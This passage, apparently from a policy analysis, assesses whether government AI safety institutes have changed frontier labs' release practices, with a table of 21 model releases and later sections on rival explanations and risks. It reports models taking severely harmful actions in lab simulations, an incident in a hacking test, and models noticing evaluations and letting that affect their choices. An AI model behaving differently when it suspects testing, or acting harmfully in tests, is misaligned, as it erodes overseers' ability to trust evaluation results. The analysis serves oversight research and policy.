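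Parliament or Congress could also require labs to give testers early access to a model but leave the decision to release it with the lab. That would deal with the known failures over Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the testers got the model late or not at all, and it would give politicians much less power to abuse than if they could block releases. However, a lab could still release a model after reading an alarming report on it.

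## Measuring the effect on lab practice

A lab that gets a worrying report before a launch can repair the model, postpone the release or carry on as planned. Four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest, help to judge how often the institutes have made a difference:

- Mention: the lab, or failing that the institute or its government, confirms that a test took place.
- Repair: the lab fixes a fault that the institute found.
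- Release change: the lab delays, limits or cancels a release because of the institute's test.
- Decisive influence: the lab would not have made the repair or the release change without the institute.

A lab's mention of government testing is weak evidence of influence because it takes the lab no effort and may even help sell the model. A repair takes engineers' time, and a release change can lose the lab weeks of sales, so a lab is unlikely to make either unless it believes the finding. Decisive influence matters most to a government funding an institute, but it is by far the hardest to show.

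### What the lab would have done anyway

Labs release each model only once, so there is no untested copy to compare it with. Comparing tested models with untested ones doesn't work well either, because the labs that invite testers in are probably more careful and would have fixed more faults anyway.

Other testers are often looking for the same faults. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists nine outside testers for one model, apparently GPT-5, including AISI and CAISI. Three of the others (SecureBio, Gray Swan and FAR.AI) also looked for ways to misuse the model in biology. If, for illustration, each of those three had an independent 30% chance of finding a given weakness that AISI found, all three would miss it about 34% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). AISI's report would then be decisive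 for at most about a third of its findings, and for fewer if OpenAI's own staff found some of the weaknesses the three testers missed.

An institute can also influence a lab without leaving any visible evidence, because a lab that expects a test may fix its model's worst faults beforehand, and the testers then find little. Sometimes a lab is right to change nothing after a test. For example, NIST published results showing that o1 performed largely on par with other models, which gave OpenAI no obvious reason to delay it.

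Continuous testing also makes effects harder to trace. OpenAI describes AISI's work on its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration rather than one tied to a particular launch. This is probably better for the safeguards, but it means the effect can't be seen in any single release.

September 2026 came close to a natural experiment, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 before release but did not get Mythos 5.1. eWeek reports that Mythos 5.1 did better in Anthropic's simulations, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic had learned what to look for from AISI's July incident, so the institute may have helped to improve a model it never received. However, the release came only five weeks after the incident, and Anthropic may already have finished most of the training when the incident occurred.

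Labs could make an institute's effect easier to judge by recording their planned release date, intended safeguards and known weaknesses before the institute reports its results, and leaving a sealed copy with an outside auditor. The auditor could later check which repairs and delays were new. If a lab repaired a fault that wasn't on its list, that would be fairly good evidence that the institute prompted the repair, though another tester might still have found the fault before launch.

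### Twenty-one releases

The table counts two versions of the same model as one release. An entry marked "unconfirmed" could still be a "yes", because the lab may have kept the detail private or included it in its system card.

| Release | Institute | Timing | Version tested | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (March 2024) | AISI had no early access | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | AISI | Before | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
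| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Both | Before | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| o1 (December 2024) | Both | Before | Early version | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | AISI | After | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Both | Before and after | Several, from unprotected to fully protected | Repair: patches, better detection, restructured safeguards |
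| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Both | Before and after | Public version (CAISI); safeguard prototypes (AISI) | Repair: two vulnerabilities; biological safeguards |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Both | Before | Safeguard prototypes and reduced-safeguard versions (AISI) | Repair: biological safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Before | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | AISI | Before | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
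| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | Before | Pre-release snapshot | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | AISI | Very probably before | Unconfirmed | Limited release, based on Anthropic's own tests |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | AISI | Before | Copy that refused less often; safeguards | Repair: several safeguard updates |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Both | AISI before release; CAISI before the models' full return | Old and new safeguards (CAISI) | Possible release change: an earlier return |
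| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | AISI | Before | Safeguards, in several rounds | Repair: work to block reported jailbreaks |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | AISI | Before | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI had no early access; American institute unconfirmed | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI | Before | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Limited release; any link to an institute unconfirmed |
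| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | AISI | Very probably before | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by November 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

At least one institute tested 17 of the 21 releases, 16 of them certainly or very probably before the public could use the model. Five releases reached the grade of repair. Some of those repairs are uncertain, because AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards and expected to find more jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. No release reached the grade of decisive influence, and none clearly reached release change, though Fable 5 may have, because CAISI's tests may have brought the model back sooner.

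The count of repairs is a minimum. Five of the 17 tests (29%) led to announced repairs, but the true figure would be 100% if the other 12 all led to repairs that nobody announced. The public record can't narrow that range much. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and shared the results mainly with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The table includes only about a third of those models.

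Limited releases are weak evidence of the institutes' influence, because in the best-documented cases the lab acted on its own tests or at the White House's request. Google later limited the first release of Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders and partners, pending further safety and performance testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). An institute's finding may have contributed to that decision, but Google may also have limited the release because the product was unfinished.

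The table also treats every test as equal, which makes the test of GPT-6 Astra look more thorough than it may have been. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and could resume most of its testing only around the end of September. Astra came out on 3 September, so AISI may not have run its most demanding hacking tests on it, even though it was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

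The Fable 5.2 entry is better news for AISI. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, about a month after the White House reportedly dropped its objection to British testing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a chapter-by-chapter commentary by the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the system card has a section on AISI's tests. AISI had very probably regained early access to Anthropic's models by the time of the release.

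### Effects that take longer

An institute can change how a lab tests its models without changing any particular release. UK AISI's clearest attempt to do this is Inspect, the testing software it made open source in spring 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way to score the answers. Inspect runs the model, lets it use tools over many steps, and can use a second model to score the answers. UK AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents, and software for analysing what the agents did.

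A lab can use Inspect without sharing a model with AISI, so the software could spread AISI's methods even to labs that refuse access. It could also make results easier to compare, which would be useful because a change of settings can move a model's score by several points. It is unclear how much the big labs rely on Inspect when they decide whether to release a model. Download figures wouldn't show this, because students can download the program too. A system card that named the software and the settings would be much better evidence.

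System cards now cover outside testing in more detail. In April 2025 Google mentioned outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro without naming them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has four sections headed "Independent External Safety Testing", including separate ones for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. The institutes can take some credit for making outside tests normal. But California has required large developers to report on outside evaluators since January 2026, and Google has signed the European code that calls for independent tests. Either could explain the new sections without the institutes' influence.

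The institutes have had a less visible effect on safety frameworks. Google published its first one in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and updated it twice in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). AISI also invited labs to a conference in 2024 to speed up work on such frameworks. The timing suggests that British diplomacy may have hurried Google along, but it does not show that a test result changed the rules. A later version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving "external parties" where "required or appropriate". There is no mention of an institute in that provision, and it seems to leave much of the decision to Google. A rule requiring an institute to test any model above a certain threshold before release would be stronger evidence of influence.

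Anthropic credits the institutes with improving how it reasons about risk. It wrote in 2025 that CAISI and AISI had challenged its assumptions about monitoring, rapid response and the evidence it needed, and had helped it see where its threat models required more support. This benefit is less specific than a repaired flaw but could matter more, because a better standard of evidence applies to every later model. But such praise is easy to give. Anthropic also said in its card for Mythos Preview that it would use the card's findings, which include outside tests, to guide later releases and their safeguards.

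In July 2026 Anthropic still described the risk from Fable 5's own misbehaviour as very low. It raised its rating to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after incidents in hacking tests. Only one of several such incidents that summer occurred in an AISI test, so the change can't be attributed to AISI alone. But that test, which went badly wrong, may have affected Anthropic's official view of its models more than many that went smoothly.

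AISI has also begun testing the systems that labs use to monitor their own AI agents, and in October 2026 it published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. Both are too recent to show much effect, as is NIST's guidance. The US institute's practices for measuring how much AI helps people were still a draft in December 2026, so labs had no final version to adopt.

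### Who else could have caused the changes

Labs' own safety frameworks explain some precautions better than the institutes' influence does. When Astra reached "Critical", OpenAI's framework required stronger protections, so OpenAI added stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and an alignment test that a model must pass before anyone uses it internally. But frameworks leave a lot to judgement. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, though usually with good results. Labs can also change the thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of them, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Nobody can tell whether an institute's score triggered a precaution unless it was clear in advance which score would do so.

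Private evaluators are a stronger rival. Google used Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others, to test Gemini 3, according to Google DeepMind (2025). METR contributed a capabilities report to the Fable 5.2 card.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, shows how closely a private group can examine a lab's safety claims. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.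 Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Neither institute appears to have published a review comparable to METR's of a lab's whole argument for why its models are safe enough. Frank, well-informed criticism can therefore come from outside government, and some of the caution that looks like the institutes' work may come from groups like METR. However, METR, like the institutes, needs the lab's permission, and it can't draw on secret knowledge of weapons. There is not yet evidence that its review has had more influence than the institutes' tests, since no change at Anthropic has been confirmed to result from it.

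*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary tests. In principle, an outside evaluator could then test a lab's model without the lab seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model. That would remove one practical obstacle to using more outside testers, though someone would still have to choose the questions well.

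Commercial motives and White House pressure account for much of the rest. OpenAI would have wanted to fix a flaw that let attackers impersonate its customers, no matter who found it. In the ten weeks before Fable 5's return, Anthropic dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, several national security agencies and the Commerce Department, of which CAISI was only one part. Anthropic promised earlier access and more computing power after an export ban, which is a far stronger incentive than a critical test report.

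These rival explanations are weakest for the repairs of 2025, because the labs themselves named the institute and the fault, and described the change that followed. OpenAI or another tester might have found the same weaknesses later, but repairing them sooner is still a real effect because it gives attackers less time to use them.

Research has not settled how much the institutes have changed lab practice. The Future of Life Institute compares who tested a model and for how long. Simula compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how transparent and verifiable they were. These studies measure access and disclosure, and a lab could do well on both while ignoring every finding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has been highly effective. That is plausible for its technical work, but it doesn't establish what labs would have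 done without AISI.

### How testing could make practice worse

The most serious risk is false assurance. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how often Anthropic's models notice they are being tested and let that affect a real choice. By Anthropic's measure, Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The model's card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

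The missing estimate could matter a little or a lot. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of all tests, but never in the 43% where it noticed the test. Its rate in the remaining tests would be about 1.8% (0.01 / 0.57), which is higher but not alarming. But if the measuring tool had missed many cases where the model noticed the test, the model's behaviour outside tests could be far worse. Government testers face the same problem, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that test results are therefore a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

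Labs can also use testing as publicity. Anthropic, for instance, repeated CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards in a post announcing that the product was back on sale. Britain's refusal to certify models as safe only partly prevents this, because a lab can still advertise that a government tested its model and let readers assume the model is safe. An institute could reduce the problem by publishing a sentence or two of its own whenever a lab cites its work.

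But independent tests can also counter publicity. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* uses AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems to question Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview.

The last risk is that labs concentrate their effort on what the institutes test. Both institutes tested the model that was apparently GPT-5 on hacking, biology and chemistry. These are sensible priorities that labs' own frameworks also include, so the institutes aren't solely responsible for the concentration. But safety teams have limited time, and AISI's red team found some safeguards much weaker outside the areas that companies had concentrated on. A lab that spends its last week before a launch blocking hacking jailbreaks has less time to check how its chatbot responds to a user in distress. AISI's agreement with Microsoft does cover users in sensitive situations, which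 should help a little.
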